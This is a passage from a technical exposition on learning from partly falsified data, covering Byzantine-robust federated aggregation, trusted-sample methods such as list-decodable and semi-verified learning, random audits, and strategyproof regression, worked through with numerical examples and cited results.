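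No rule can fully solve this problem. Suppose the server receives 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 and is told that one of them is false. If the false update is 0.5, the honest mean is 1.5. If it is 3.0, the honest mean is 0.875. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so its answer must be off by at least 0.31 in one of them. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar pair of indistinguishable problems to prove a lower limit on the error of a class of training methods. More records per hospital won't help if the hospitals' patients really differ.

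Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, worked out how large this floor is for standard training with a robust rule. They rate a rule by a number κ (kappa), such that its squared distance from the honest mean is never more than κ times the average squared spread of the honest updates. They describe the spread with two constants. G measures how far honest gradients differ even at the point where they average to zero, and B measures how much the differences grow in proportion to the average gradient. When training settles, the squared length of the honest participants' average gradient can still be of order

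κG² / (1 − κB²).

Ruan and colleagues also constructed problems in which this much error is unavoidable, so a sharper analysis can't remove it.

The formula shows that an honest majority may not be enough. Even the best rule has a κ of at least f/(n − 2f). The guarantee needs κB² to be less than 1, which means that the share of liars must be less than

1 / (2 + B²).

That is one half if B is zero, one third if B is 1 and one sixth if B is 2.

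Honest updates also differ because participants often compute them from small random batches of records. Ruan and colleagues showed that participants can fix this part of the problem by sending a running average of their recent gradients, a technique called momentum. In one experiment, 17 participants, all honest, trained a classifier of handwritten digits. When they had similar data but used one record at a time, robust rules with momentum did about as well as the plain mean. When they had very different data and used batches of 64, the robust rules did noticeably worse, with or without momentum.

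Better rules for combining updates are unlikely to lower the error floor much. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) presents a rule whose eventual error is of order εG² and gives a lower bound of the same order. Adding a privacy requirement makes the problem harder. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) studies servers that must also limit what the model reveals about any one participant. Its lower bound for arbitrary data doesn't depend on the number of records per participant, so collecting more records from each participant can't reduce the bound.

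Another approach makes honest updates more alike before combining them. The server can average the updates in random pairs and then apply a robust rule to the averages. This halves the variance among honest updates, but one liar among ten participants then corrupts one of five averages. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) instead splits the model. Everyone trains a shared part that turns inputs into features, and each participant keeps a private final layer fitted to their own data. Honest participants then disagree less about the shared part as training continues and their data grow. This only works if such a shared part exists, and it produces a separate model for each participant.

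### When the plain mean does better

The trimmed mean was clearly the better choice against a participant who sent −10, but a participant who can only falsify labels may be unable to send anything so extreme. In a simple classifier, a record's gradient is its inputs multiplied by the gap between the label and the model's predicted probability. That gap is never more than 1, which limits how far false labels can move an update.

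If the liar can go no further than a false update of 0.5, the plain mean of 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 is 1.3, while the trimmed mean is still 1.0. The mean of the four honest updates is 1.5, so the plain mean is off by 0.2 and the trimmed mean by 0.5. Most of the trimmed mean's error comes from discarding the honest 3.0. In this example, the plain mean is closer to the honest updates' mean for any false update between −1 and about 2.

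| Fifth participant sends | Plain mean | Error | Trimmed mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Peng and colleagues turned this comparison into a theorem. Let A be the largest distance between a liar's gradient and the honest average, and ξ (xi) the largest distance between an honest participant's gradient and that average. With the plain mean, the squared gradient left after long training is of order ε²A². With a robust rule, it is of order ρ²ξ², where ρ (rho) measures the quality of the rule and is at least the smaller of ε/(1 − 2ε) and 1. In the example, ε is 0.2, A is 1.0 and ξ is 1.5. Taking square roots, the plain mean's error is 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2, and the best error a robust rule can guarantee is ⅓ × 1.5 = 0.5.

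They also proved that no rule that ignores participants' identities can guarantee an error below the order of ε² times the smaller of A² and ξ². For a standard classifier, A is at most of the same order as ξ when each honest participant holds a different class of data. The plain mean is then order-optimal, meaning no such rule can improve on its guarantee by more than a constant factor.

When there are few liars, the theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The corresponding bound for the trimmed mean is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². This factor is 25 at ε = 0.4 but only 1.6 at ε = 0.1, so both rules are order-optimal at low ε. The case for the plain mean at low ε therefore depends on experiments.

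In these experiments, ten participants trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits. One of them falsified labels by changing a digit b to 9 − b. Peng and colleagues varied the share of labels that this participant flipped and how unevenly the digits were spread among the participants. They compared the plain mean with the trimmed mean and three other rules. Centred clipping limits how far any update can pull the result, FABA repeatedly drops the update furthest from the mean, and LFighter groups similar gradients and discards the group that looks falsified. The table gives the percentage of test digits that the model classified correctly.

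| Spread of digits | Labels flipped | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | None | 94.4 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| Nearly even | All | 94.2 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| Uneven | None | 94.1 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| Uneven | All | 83.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| Extremely uneven | None | 94.6 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
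| Extremely uneven | All | 85.1 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

When the data were spread extremely unevenly across participants, the plain mean did best at every rate of flipping, though it still lost more than nine points when the liar flipped every label. When the spread was less uneven and the liar flipped every label, FABA and LFighter beat it by about 11 points. A liar who flips everything is probably easy to spot as long as the honest participants' data overlap somewhat. The plain mean also did best when each participant held only one class of data, both for digits and for a standard set of small photographs. In that setting, it generally stayed ahead with two or three liars among the ten participants.

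An earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues gave the opposite result. They split the same set of digits at random among 40 machines, two of which flipped labels in the same way. The accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with the plain mean, but only to 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The findings are compatible because random splitting makes honest updates alike, so the trimmed mean loses little by discarding some of them, and a flipped update is further from the honest average than any honest one. The amount of harm also depends on the model, since Peng and colleagues' neural network lost hardly any accuracy when the digits were spread nearly evenly.

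### What robust rules cost honest participants

The rows with no flipped labels show how much accuracy is lost by using a robust rule when everyone is honest. When the data was spread extremely unevenly, the trimmed mean reached 80.1% accuracy and the plain mean 94.6%. This 14.5-point loss is larger than the one the liar caused under the plain mean by flipping every label.

The likely reason is that only one or two participants had many examples of a particular digit. The updates that could teach the model to recognise that digit were also the ones that looked unusual. Accuracy would drop by about this much if the model stopped recognising one or two of the ten digits. Peng and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so this is a guess.

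Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that any rule able to withstand f liars among n participants is biased even when no one lies, and that the bias grows with the spread of the honest updates. In the running example without the fifth participant, trimming one update from each end gives 1.05 instead of 1.5. Most of the loss falls on the participant who sent 3.0, because the model then fits the other three.

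The threshold rule of Chaudhuri and colleagues drops sources with a high known rate of falsification. It loses little because every source samples the same population. But if the least reliable hospital is the only one that treats a certain disease, dropping it removes that disease from the training data.

### Matching the defence to what participants can falsify

How the server should combine updates depends first on whether participants can send arbitrary ones. If they control their own software, a single participant can ruin a plain mean, so the server needs a robust rule despite its drawbacks. If they can only change labels, the plain mean is a serious option when honest participants' data differ greatly, and a robust rule is usually safer when their data are similar. A participant who can also invent inputs is an intermediate case, because the limit on false updates depends on the size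 of the inputs. The server would have to enforce that limit before relying on the plain mean.

These results concern average error, so a plain mean that performs well overall may still be open to targeted falsification by a single participant.

Before adopting a robust rule, a learner should test it in a simulation where every participant is honest and their data differ as much as they do in reality. Comparing the rule's accuracy with the plain mean's for each participant shows whose accuracy the rule reduces. Overall accuracy can hide these losses. If a hospital has 1% of the patients, the model could misdiagnose all of them and overall accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point. Once real training begins, the server can't measure each participant's accuracy itself because it has no access to their data. It has to rely on the participants' own reports of how well the model works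 for them, and a participant who falsified an update can falsify that report too.

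## Using a small trusted sample when most reports may be false

In federated training, the server often has nothing to check participants' reports against, but many other learners can verify a few records themselves, for instance by visiting a factory or paying a specialist to examine a photograph. These records form a trusted sample. It is usually much too small to learn from directly, but it can make a large set of reports usable even when most are false.

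### Why the reports alone can't settle the answer

Suppose 1,000 people report the level of a pollutant in a river. Only 300 of them are honest, and their measurements follow a normal distribution centred on 9 with a standard deviation of 1. The other 700 are liars who understate the level. Half of them give reports centred on 6 and half give reports centred on 3, both with the same spread as the honest reports.

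The mean of all the reports is 5.85 and the median is about 5.8, so using either would select a false group. Picking the largest group also fails, because both false groups are larger than the honest one. No method can identify the honest group from these reports alone, because the 1,000 numbers could be exactly the same if the true level were 6, with 300 honest people in the middle group and everyone else lying. The numbers could also be the same if the true level were 3.

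This problem arises whenever liars are at least as numerous as honest reporters, since they can then imitate an honest population with a different answer. But each convincing imitation requires many records. If 300 of 1,000 records are honest, a false group needs about 300 records to pass as honest, so the data can contain at most three separate groups of that size, including the honest one.

### A short list that contains a good answer

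Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, used this limit to develop a general method for learning when most of the data may be false. They write α (alpha) for the honest share of the records, 1 − ε. In list-decodable learning, the learner produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be within a stated distance of the truth. The list typically has about 1/α candidates. In the river example, the list would be 3, 6 and 9.

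With many numbers per record, the groups are much harder to find. The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues works roughly as follows:

1. Give each record its own estimate of the answer. Choose all the estimates together so that each fits its record well, while keeping them inside as small an ellipse as possible.
2. For each record, look for an average of many other records' estimates that also fits it well. The average must draw on at least αn/2 estimates, or 150 in the river example.
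3. If the ellipse is still too large, reduce the weight of the records that no such average fits, and go back to step 1.
4. Group the estimates into clusters, repeat the procedure within each cluster, and report one candidate for each large cluster that remains.

Because every record has its own estimate, a false record can influence the honest estimates only by stretching the ellipse. To stretch it far, the record's estimate must differ from most others, and step 3 then reduces the record's weight. Honest records have many others like them, and the proof shows that they keep at least half of their total weight. A group of 350 liars who agree with each other also survives the reweighting, and the learner returns their answer as one of the candidates.

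When the learner is estimating a mean, the algorithm needs at least d/α records with d numbers each, and a bound σ on the honest records' standard deviation in every direction. The best candidate is then within a constant times

σ√(log(2/α)/α)

of the true mean. At α = 0.3 this is about 2.5σ, which is useless for a single pollutant reading. With 10,000 numbers per record it is much more informative, since even an honest record is typically about 100σ from the true mean.

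The method also applies to training if the error being minimised is convex and the honest gradients don't vary too much in any direction. For some tasks, though, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Charikar and colleagues give the example of a standard linear classifier, where the guarantee allows a larger error than giving every input a 50% chance of either label. Their model also assumes that liars only add false records. If liars can replace honest records, the error bound may grow by a factor of up to 1/√α, about 1.8 here.

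### Choosing from the list with a few checked records

Semi-verified learning, which Charikar and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses a trusted sample to choose among the candidates. Suppose the learner takes two measurements of the river, each as variable as an honest report, and picks the candidate closest to their average. The learner then has at most a 3.4% chance of picking the wrong one.

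Two measurements alone would give an average with a typical error of 0.7. By using them to identify the honest group, the learner can average about 300 honest reports and reduce the typical error to about 0.06. Reaching that precision without the reports would take 300 trusted measurements. (This assumes that no liars have joined the honest group. A few who report values slightly below 9 could still shift its average.)

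The learner needs more checks to distinguish candidates that are closer together. If two candidate means are one standard deviation apart, the learner errs when the average of k trusted records is off by more than half a standard deviation toward the wrong one. The probability of this is Φ(−√k/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. It first falls below 5% at k = 11.

This calculation does not depend on the number of measurements in each record. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares candidates two at a time. The learner draws a line through the two candidates, averages the trusted records' positions along it, and picks the candidate nearer that average. It then chooses a candidate that wins all its comparisons.

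The number of trusted records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates on the list. If one candidate is exactly right and the others are at least one standard deviation from it, 44 trusted records are enough to keep the chance of error at or below 5% with 100 candidates, and 114 are enough with a million.

### Longer lists and smaller honest minorities

A trusted sample can't improve on the best candidate, which may be a long way from the truth. Chen and colleagues showed that a longer list can contain a more accurate answer. They studied honest data that follow a normal distribution with the same known variance in every direction. To guarantee a candidate within t standard deviations of the true mean, the list needs about

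exp(log²(1/α) / t²)

candidates, up to a constant in the exponent. This number doesn't depend on the dimension, and no method can guarantee the same accuracy with a substantially shorter list.

With α = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the formula gives about 330 candidates if the constant is 1, and choosing among them takes on the order of 23 trusted records. If each record has 10,000 coordinates, a learner who ignored the reports and averaged only trusted records would need about 40,000 of them. But the number of untrusted records the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of candidates, and for 330 candidates it exceeds 10¹⁰⁰. So far, the result mainly shows that the reports contain enough information, and there is still no practical way to extract it.

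Even a tiny honest minority can be enough to learn from when each rater answers several questions. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) considers yes-or-no questions, where each rater answers r of them, chosen at random. Suppose r is 2, and 30% of raters are honest and never make mistakes. Any pair of questions has four possible pairs of answers, and the true pair receives at least 30% of the responses. At most three of the four can receive that many, so the learner can rule out at least one for every pair of questions.

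These exclusions leave only a limited number of substantially different sets of answers to the whole questionnaire. A trusted sample of questions then picks out a set that is almost entirely correct, and its size doesn't depend on the length of the questionnaire. If honest raters get each question wrong with probability p, the method works as long as

α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r.

With ten answers per rater and no honest mistakes, the share of honest raters only has to exceed 1 in 1,024. With two answers each and a 10% error rate, it has to exceed 30.9%, so the 30% in the example would no longer be enough. At the threshold, liars can make every pattern of answers equally common, and the reports then contain no information about the truth.

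The number of raters must also exceed the number of questions raised to the power r. For 1,000 questions, this requires more than a million raters if each answers two questions, and more than 10³⁰ if each answers ten. The figure of 1 in 1,024 is therefore a theoretical limit that no real survey could approach.

### Finding reliable raters from a manager's checks

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies similar ideas to the problem of a manager who wants to select the best items from a large collection, such as essays or product reviews. Each rater scores some randomly assigned items, and the manager scores a few personally. An unknown share α of the raters are reliable, and the rest may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave.

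Without the manager's scores, the task is impossible when α is below one half. Dishonest raters can copy the reliable raters' pattern of scores but attach the scores to different items, so the two groups look equally consistent.

Reliable raters broadly agree on which items are best, so they form one large cluster. If they make up a fraction α of all raters, there can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size, and the manager's scores can be used to choose which to trust. In a large collection, however, two raters will rarely have scored the same item. The algorithm therefore estimates which items each rater would have put at the top, assuming that a small number of patterns can describe most raters' choices. It then averages the estimated choices of the raters who agree best with the manager.

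Suppose the manager wants the best share β of the items, scores run from 0 to 1, and the selected items' average quality may fall short of the true best by γ (gamma). With as many raters as items, each rater needs to supply on the order of

1 / (β α³ γ⁴)

scores, and the manager on the order of

log(1/(αβγ)) / (β γ²).

Neither number depends on the size of the collection, but if there are more items than raters, each rater's workload rises in proportion. The table shows both workloads, without constants, for selecting the best fifth of the items when 30% of raters are reliable.

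| Permitted shortfall in quality | Scores from each rater | Scores from the manager |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 116,000 | 550 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 million | 2,600 |

The manager's workload is feasible for a company and close to the minimum for any method. The raters' workload is unrealistic. In the second row, each rater would have to score more than a million items, which is impossible if the collection has only a million. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their bound for raters is probably not the best possible. Their theorem shows that a manager doesn't have to check more items as the collection grows, but it doesn't show that the algorithm would work with the 50 or 100 scores a typical rater might supply.

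The proof also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and rank items in roughly the same order as the manager. They may be harsher or more lenient overall, and they may be quite inaccurate. For yes-or-no scores, matching the manager's view three times in five is enough, though the guaranteed quality is then lower. Quality means the rating the manager would give on average, so a biased manager will select raters who share the bias.

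### Weighting whole sources against a reference set

Untrusted data often arrive in large batches from a few dozen laboratories, websites or companies. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) compare each batch with a trusted sample, which they call the reference set, and give more weight to sources whose data resemble it.

They measure resemblance by a source's discrepancy. To calculate it, the learner compares each predictor's average error on the source with its average error on the reference set, and takes the largest difference for any predictor under consideration. If source i has mᵢ records and discrepancy dᵢ, the learner chooses weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

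Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ).

The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set, and the second favours using as much data as possible. The learner chooses λ, which sets the balance between them, by testing different values on the reference set. A very small λ puts all the weight on the closest source, while a very large one weights every record equally.

Konstantinov and Lampert trained classifiers to recognise 85 attributes of animals in photographs. They had a reference set and 59 other sources, each with 500 images, and corrupted some of the other sources in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images. With 40 sources corrupted, their method was clearly better than training on everything in 438 of the 510 combinations of attribute and corruption, and clearly better than using only the reference set in 475. It was never clearly worse than either. With only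 ten sources corrupted, taking a geometric median of separately trained classifiers did about as well as their method in 478 combinations, so the reference set mattered most when most sources were corrupted.

The gain was smaller in a test on reviews of 957 Amazon products, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. For each product, the learner had 100 reference reviews and 100 reviews of every other product. The average error was 28.9% with weighting, 30.1% with the reference reviews alone and 31.2% with all the data weighted equally. The other products' reviews were less relevant, but nobody had falsified them for the experiment.

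None of the corruptions in these tests was designed to evade the weighting. The theory also assumes that each source draws its records independently from a fixed distribution, but a liar who has seen the reference set could tailor a batch to match it. A source that falsifies only 1% of its records doesn't need to see the reference set to go unnoticed, because it can't change any predictor's error rate on its data by more than one percentage point, and chance alone can easily move an error rate measured on 100 reference records by five points. The method can therefore suppress a thoroughly bad source, but it will miss a few false records in a good one.

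### How many random checks it takes to catch a falsifier

A learner can also check records to find out whether a particular reporter is lying. If a reporter falsifies a share q of a large number of records, the chance that n random checks all miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, the learner needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q),

which is about 3/q when q is small.

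| Share of records falsified | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures apply only if checks detect every false record they cover. If checks detect only half of them, catching someone who falsifies 10% of their records takes 59 checks instead of 29. The figures also apply only if the reporter has supplied many more records than the learner checks. If exactly one of the reporter's 1,000 records is false, the learner has to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

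Checking every reporter this thoroughly takes a lot of work. In the earlier example of 200 reporters and 10,000 records, 29 checks per reporter would total 5,800. But the five liars in that example falsified everything they submitted, so one check per reporter would have exposed them all. Someone who lies rarely is much harder to catch but also supplies fewer false records, and robust estimation can usually tolerate a small number. Penalties can make infrequent checks a stronger deterrent.

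If each check reliably establishes the truth, random checks across the whole dataset can also give an upper limit on ε, which automatic detectors can't. If 299 checks find nothing false, the learner can be 95% confident that ε is below 1%. If 30 out of 300 records turn out to be false, a 95% confidence interval for ε runs from about 7% to 14%.

### How a trusted sample can fail

These calculations all assume that reporters don't know which records the learner will check. If a company always audits the first 3,000 records of each batch, a supplier can report those honestly and falsify the rest, and the audit will find nothing. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid this by having the manager score items only after the raters have finished. Many companies instead mix in questions with known answers, sometimes called gold questions. These stop working once raters recognise them, which is likely if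 a company reuses them and raters share notes. They also don't suit tasks with many good answers, such as translating a paragraph.

A trusted sample can also be accurate but unrepresentative. Suppose the learner measures the river only at weekends, when a nearby factory slows down and the level falls from 9 to 7. The average of the trusted measurements will be closer to 6 than to 9, so the learner will choose a group of liars. More weekend measurements will make this mistake more certain. A reference set from one hospital can likewise lead Konstantinov and Lampert's method to give little weight to an honest hospital with different patients. Learners often check the records that are easiest to check, and those may not represent the rest.

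Reviewers must be independent of the people they check. If half of a company's reviewers are accomplices who approve everything, checking 29 records from a supplier who falsifies 10% of them has only a 77% chance of finding a false one. If all the reviewers are accomplices, the chance is zero. A developer that checks its own AI system's statements has a similar conflict of interest.

Privacy rules can create the same problem. When sources can't reveal their data, Konstantinov and Lampert suggest sending them the reference set and letting each one calculate its own discrepancy, using secure hardware to ensure that the calculation runs correctly. But the hardware can't verify that a source has given it the same records that the source will later use for training. They also describe an alternative in which the learner keeps the reference set and asks each source for gradients, but this still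 relies on the source to answer honestly. Where the learner can access the records, it can test the checkers by giving them known false records among the others and counting how many they approve.

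## Choosing a learning rule that gives reporters no reason to lie

A trusted sample helps only when the learner can verify some records, which is impossible for opinions and often too slow for forecasts. When reporters lie because they care about the result, the learner can instead look for a strategyproof rule, under which no reporter gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. Such rules need neither payments nor checks, but they usually reduce accuracy somewhat.

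### The mean and the median

Suppose three people hold the true values 2, 4 and 9, and each wants the learner's estimate to be as close as possible to their own value. If the learner uses the mean and all three are honest, the estimate is 5. The third person can move it to 9 by reporting 21.

The median of the honest reports is 4, and nobody gains by lying. The third person can report any value above 4 without changing the median, and a report below 4 would move it further from the 9 they want. The first person can't lower it for the same reason, and the second already has the result they want.

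The median gives reporters no reason to lie, but its squared error can be larger than the mean's. Here the median, 4, gives 2² + 0² + 5² = 29, while the mean gives 3² + 1² + 4² = 26, the lowest total possible. If 51 people hold the value 0 and 50 hold the value 1, the median is 0 and its squared error is 50, nearly twice the mean's error of about 25. The median's squared error is never more than twice the mean's.

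With an even number of reports, the usual median averages the two middle values, which brings back the motive to lie. For 2, 4, 9 and 12, the estimate is 6.5. If the person with 9 reports 14 instead, the middle values become 4 and 12, and the estimate rises to 8, which is closer to 9. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) therefore defines the median as one of the two middle values. It also cites a 1980 theorem by Hervé Moulin that any strategyproof rule that treats all reporters alike is a median of the reports and some extra numbers that the learner fixed in advance.

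### Why squared error rewards lying and absolute error doesn't

In regression, each reporter gets their own prediction. The standard model assumes that the learner already knows everyone's features, and that each reporter supplies one label and wants their prediction to match their true label.

Least squares, the usual method, chooses the formula with the smallest sum of squared errors. Squaring gives distant reports extra influence. In the three-person example, suppose the third report rises from 9 to 21. The squared error on that report grows by 264 for an estimate of 4 (from 25 to 289) but by only 240 for an estimate of 5 (from 16 to 256), so the lie improves 5 relative to 4. With absolute errors, both grow by 12, and the lie doesn't change how 4 and 5 compare. It improves only estimates above 9 relative to the others. They can't become the best fit, because a sum of absolute errors has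 only one local minimum and the lie doesn't change the ranking of estimates below 9, where the best fit already was.

The same argument works for whole formulas. Under absolute-loss regression, which minimises the sum of absolute errors, a reporter whose true label is above the formula's prediction for them changes nothing by exaggerating upwards. If they report a label below the prediction instead, the prediction can only stay where it is or fall further from the truth. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia proved that, if the learner breaks ties in a fixed way, the method is group-strategyproof, meaning that no group of reporters can coordinate their lies so that one member gains and no member loses.

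Chen and colleagues extended the theorem to let the learner give reporters different weights, as long as the weights don't depend on the reports, and add a convex penalty, such as the usual penalty on large coefficients. However, quantile regression, which generalises the median by penalising errors above and below the line at different rates, is strategyproof for a single number but can reward lying when the learner fits a formula.

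Under least squares, the best lie is easy to calculate. If a reporter raises their label by 1, their prediction rises by a fixed amount between 0 and 1, called their leverage. A reporter whose prediction is too low by r can correct it completely by adding r divided by their leverage to their label. In the three-person example, everyone's leverage is 1/3 and the third person's prediction is too low by 4, so they add 12 to their true label of 9 and report 21.

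### The accuracy price of truthfulness

Until recently, nobody knew how much accuracy a strategyproof regression rule must lose. The best known guarantee for a deterministic rule was that its squared error would be at most n times that of least squares on honest data, where n is the number of reporters. Chen and colleagues had proved that no such rule could guarantee a factor below 2. With 1,000 reporters, the best achievable factor could therefore have been anywhere from 2 to 1,000.

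Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, a September preprint, settled the question. The factor is d + 1, where d is the number of coefficients in the formula, including the constant term. For a straight line, d is 2 and the factor is 3, however many people report. Their rule chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ √τᵢ |yᵢ − prediction for i|,

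where yᵢ is reporter i's label and τᵢ (tau) is their leverage. Leverage depends only on the features, which reporters can't change, so the weights don't create a new reason to lie. When the learner estimates a single number, all the weights are equal and the rule is the median.

To see why the bound holds, we can split the errors of any fit into two perpendicular parts. The first does not depend on the coefficients, and its squared length is the least-squares error. The second has length L, which better coefficients could have reduced to zero. For the median of 2, 4 and 9, the total squared error is 29, made up of a least-squares error of 26 and L² = 3. We write W for the weighted sum that the rule minimises.

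1. An error of size 1 on record i adds at most √τᵢ to L, so L is at most W.
2. The rule chose the fit with the smallest W, so its W is no larger than the least-squares fit's.
3. Leverages always add up to d. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), W for the least-squares fit is therefore at most √d times the square root of the least-squares error.

Together, these steps show that L² is at most d times the least-squares error, and adding the unavoidable part raises the factor to d + 1. In the example, L is 1.73, the median's W is 4.04, the mean's W is 4.62 and the square root of 26 is 5.10, so each step holds by a clear margin.

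Huang and colleagues also proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a smaller factor, even if the learner picks at random among several such rules. They say that OpenAI's models helped with the work, including deriving the d + 1 guarantee after the team proposed the weights. They take responsibility for the correctness of the work. Readers can check the derivation by hand, but the proofs that no smaller factor is possible are much longer.

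The guarantee is useful for short formulas but weak for long ones, since the factor is 101 for a formula with 100 coefficients. This factor is a worst case, though, and the median's squared error in the three-person example is only 12% above the minimum.

### What a lottery can add

The learner can reduce this drawback by choosing partly at random. Suppose it returns the mean half the time and a randomly chosen report otherwise. If the third person says 21, the mean moves 4 closer to their true value, but the learner has a one in six chance of returning 21 itself, which is 12 too high. The expected gain is ½ × 4 = 2 and the expected loss is ⅙ × 12 = 2, so the third person gains nothing on average from this lie or from a smaller exaggeration.

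The expected squared error of this lottery is always 1.5 times the minimum. For 2, 4 and 9 that is 39, worse than the median's 29, but on other data the median's error can approach twice the minimum.

Huang and colleagues extended the idea to regression. Their rule draws about half as many reporters as there are coefficients, fits those reports exactly, and uses least squares for whatever freedom remains. A reporter whom the learner draws already has a perfect prediction and can only lose by lying, while everyone else has less influence than under ordinary least squares. When the number drawn averages d/2, the possible gain never exceeds the possible loss. The factor is then

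2 − 1/(⌈d/2⌉ + 1),

where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up, and no rule can guarantee a better one for reporters who care about expected absolute error.

| Coefficients (d) | Factor without a lottery | Factor with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 101 | 1.98 |

The improvement is large, but it requires the learner to know how reporters feel about risk. If the third person cares about the square of the error, large errors matter disproportionately to them, and they benefit from a moderate lie. Reporting 13 moves the mean to 6.33 and lowers their expected squared error by about 1.8, even after counting the chance that the learner returns 13. Huang and colleagues proved that for such reporters, no lottery can guarantee a factor below d + 1. The rule without a lottery works for both kinds of reporter because it gives each reporter the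 closest prediction they could have obtained. A learner who doesn't know reporters' attitudes to risk should probably prefer it.

### Using an outside prediction

A learner often has a rough estimate before anyone reports. Balkanski and Zhu (2024), in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, studied how to use such an estimate when each reporter may hold several records and cares about the average error on them. This setting is harder because absolute-loss fitting on all the records is no longer strategyproof. Someone whose records are 0, 0 and 1 prefers an estimate of 0 to 1, and can lower the overall median by reporting three 0s.

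Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia had solved this for a single estimate by replacing each person's records with that person's own median. The resulting estimate can have up to three times the lowest possible absolute error. Suppose just over half the reporters have records that are almost evenly split, with slightly more 0s than 1s. The other reporters have only 1s. Most of the personal medians are 0, so the rule returns 0, although about three quarters of the records are 1s.

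Balkanski and Zhu add copies of the outside prediction to the personal medians and take the median of everything. The learner chooses a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 2, and the number of copies is (2 − γ)/(2 + γ) times the number of records. The error is at most (1 + γ) times the minimum if the prediction is right and (1 + 4/γ) times the minimum if it is arbitrarily wrong. No deterministic strategyproof rule offers a better trade-off. Setting γ = 2 adds no copies and makes both factors 3, while γ = 0.5 makes them 1.5 and 9.

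The copies are an instance of Moulin's extra numbers, so the rule remains strategyproof as long as the prediction doesn't depend on the current reports. They also limit the harm from a bad prediction. With 100 reporters who hold one record each and γ = 0.5, the learner adds 60 copies. Even a very high prediction can move the estimate only from the middle report to about the 80th of the 100.

Outside predictions help much less with classification. Balkanski and Zhu proved that when the learner has to choose among three or more possible sets of labels, any deterministic strategyproof rule that can benefit substantially from a good prediction can also have an error arbitrarily many times the minimum when the prediction is bad.

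### A laboratory test with 96 students

These theorems show that reporters gain nothing by lying, but real people may not notice. Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2012), in *Strategic behavior in regressions*, tested this with 96 students in Valencia. The students played 48 rounds in fixed groups of eight. In each round, the members had publicly known incomes of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16. Each also had a private contribution, equal to their income plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. They reported their contributions, and a computer fitted a line to the reports. Each person earned 5 units minus the distance between their true contribution and the line's prediction, or nothing if that was negative.

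Half the groups used least squares. The other half used the resistant line, a strategyproof method from the 1970s that places the line so that equally many reports are above and below it, both among the three lowest incomes and among the three highest. (Chen and colleagues later found a mistake in the original proof for the wider family of methods to which this one belongs, but they proved that resistant lines are indeed strategyproof.)

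| Average over all rounds | Least squares | Resistant line |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between report and truth | 2.79 | 1.32 |
| Slope of the fitted line (true value 1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Intercept (true value 0) | 1.45 | −0.10 |
| Earnings per round | 2.91 | 3.26 |

Students misreported about twice as much under least squares, and their lies flattened the line. If everyone had been honest, least squares would have paid them about 3.6 units per round, more than either group earned. In the journal version, Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2015) claim more cautiously that students never earned less with the resistant line.

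The comparison is complicated by the instructions for the least-squares groups, which included worked examples of profitable lies. In one, a person with an income of 16 and a contribution of 10 reports 2.3, and their earnings rise from 0.7 to 3.9. These examples probably encouraged some students to lie who wouldn't have thought of it themselves, though many real reporters also learn such tricks from each other.

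Students also kept misreporting under the resistant line, with little change over the 48 rounds. Those with incomes of 8 and 10 had no influence on the line, yet their reports were off by 1.42 and 1.26 on average, about as much as everyone else's. Lying couldn't have helped them, so confusion or indifference seems a more likely explanation than strategy. A strategyproof rule removes the reward for lying, but whoever uses it may still need to explain this to reporters and should expect some false reports.

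### Zara's store managers

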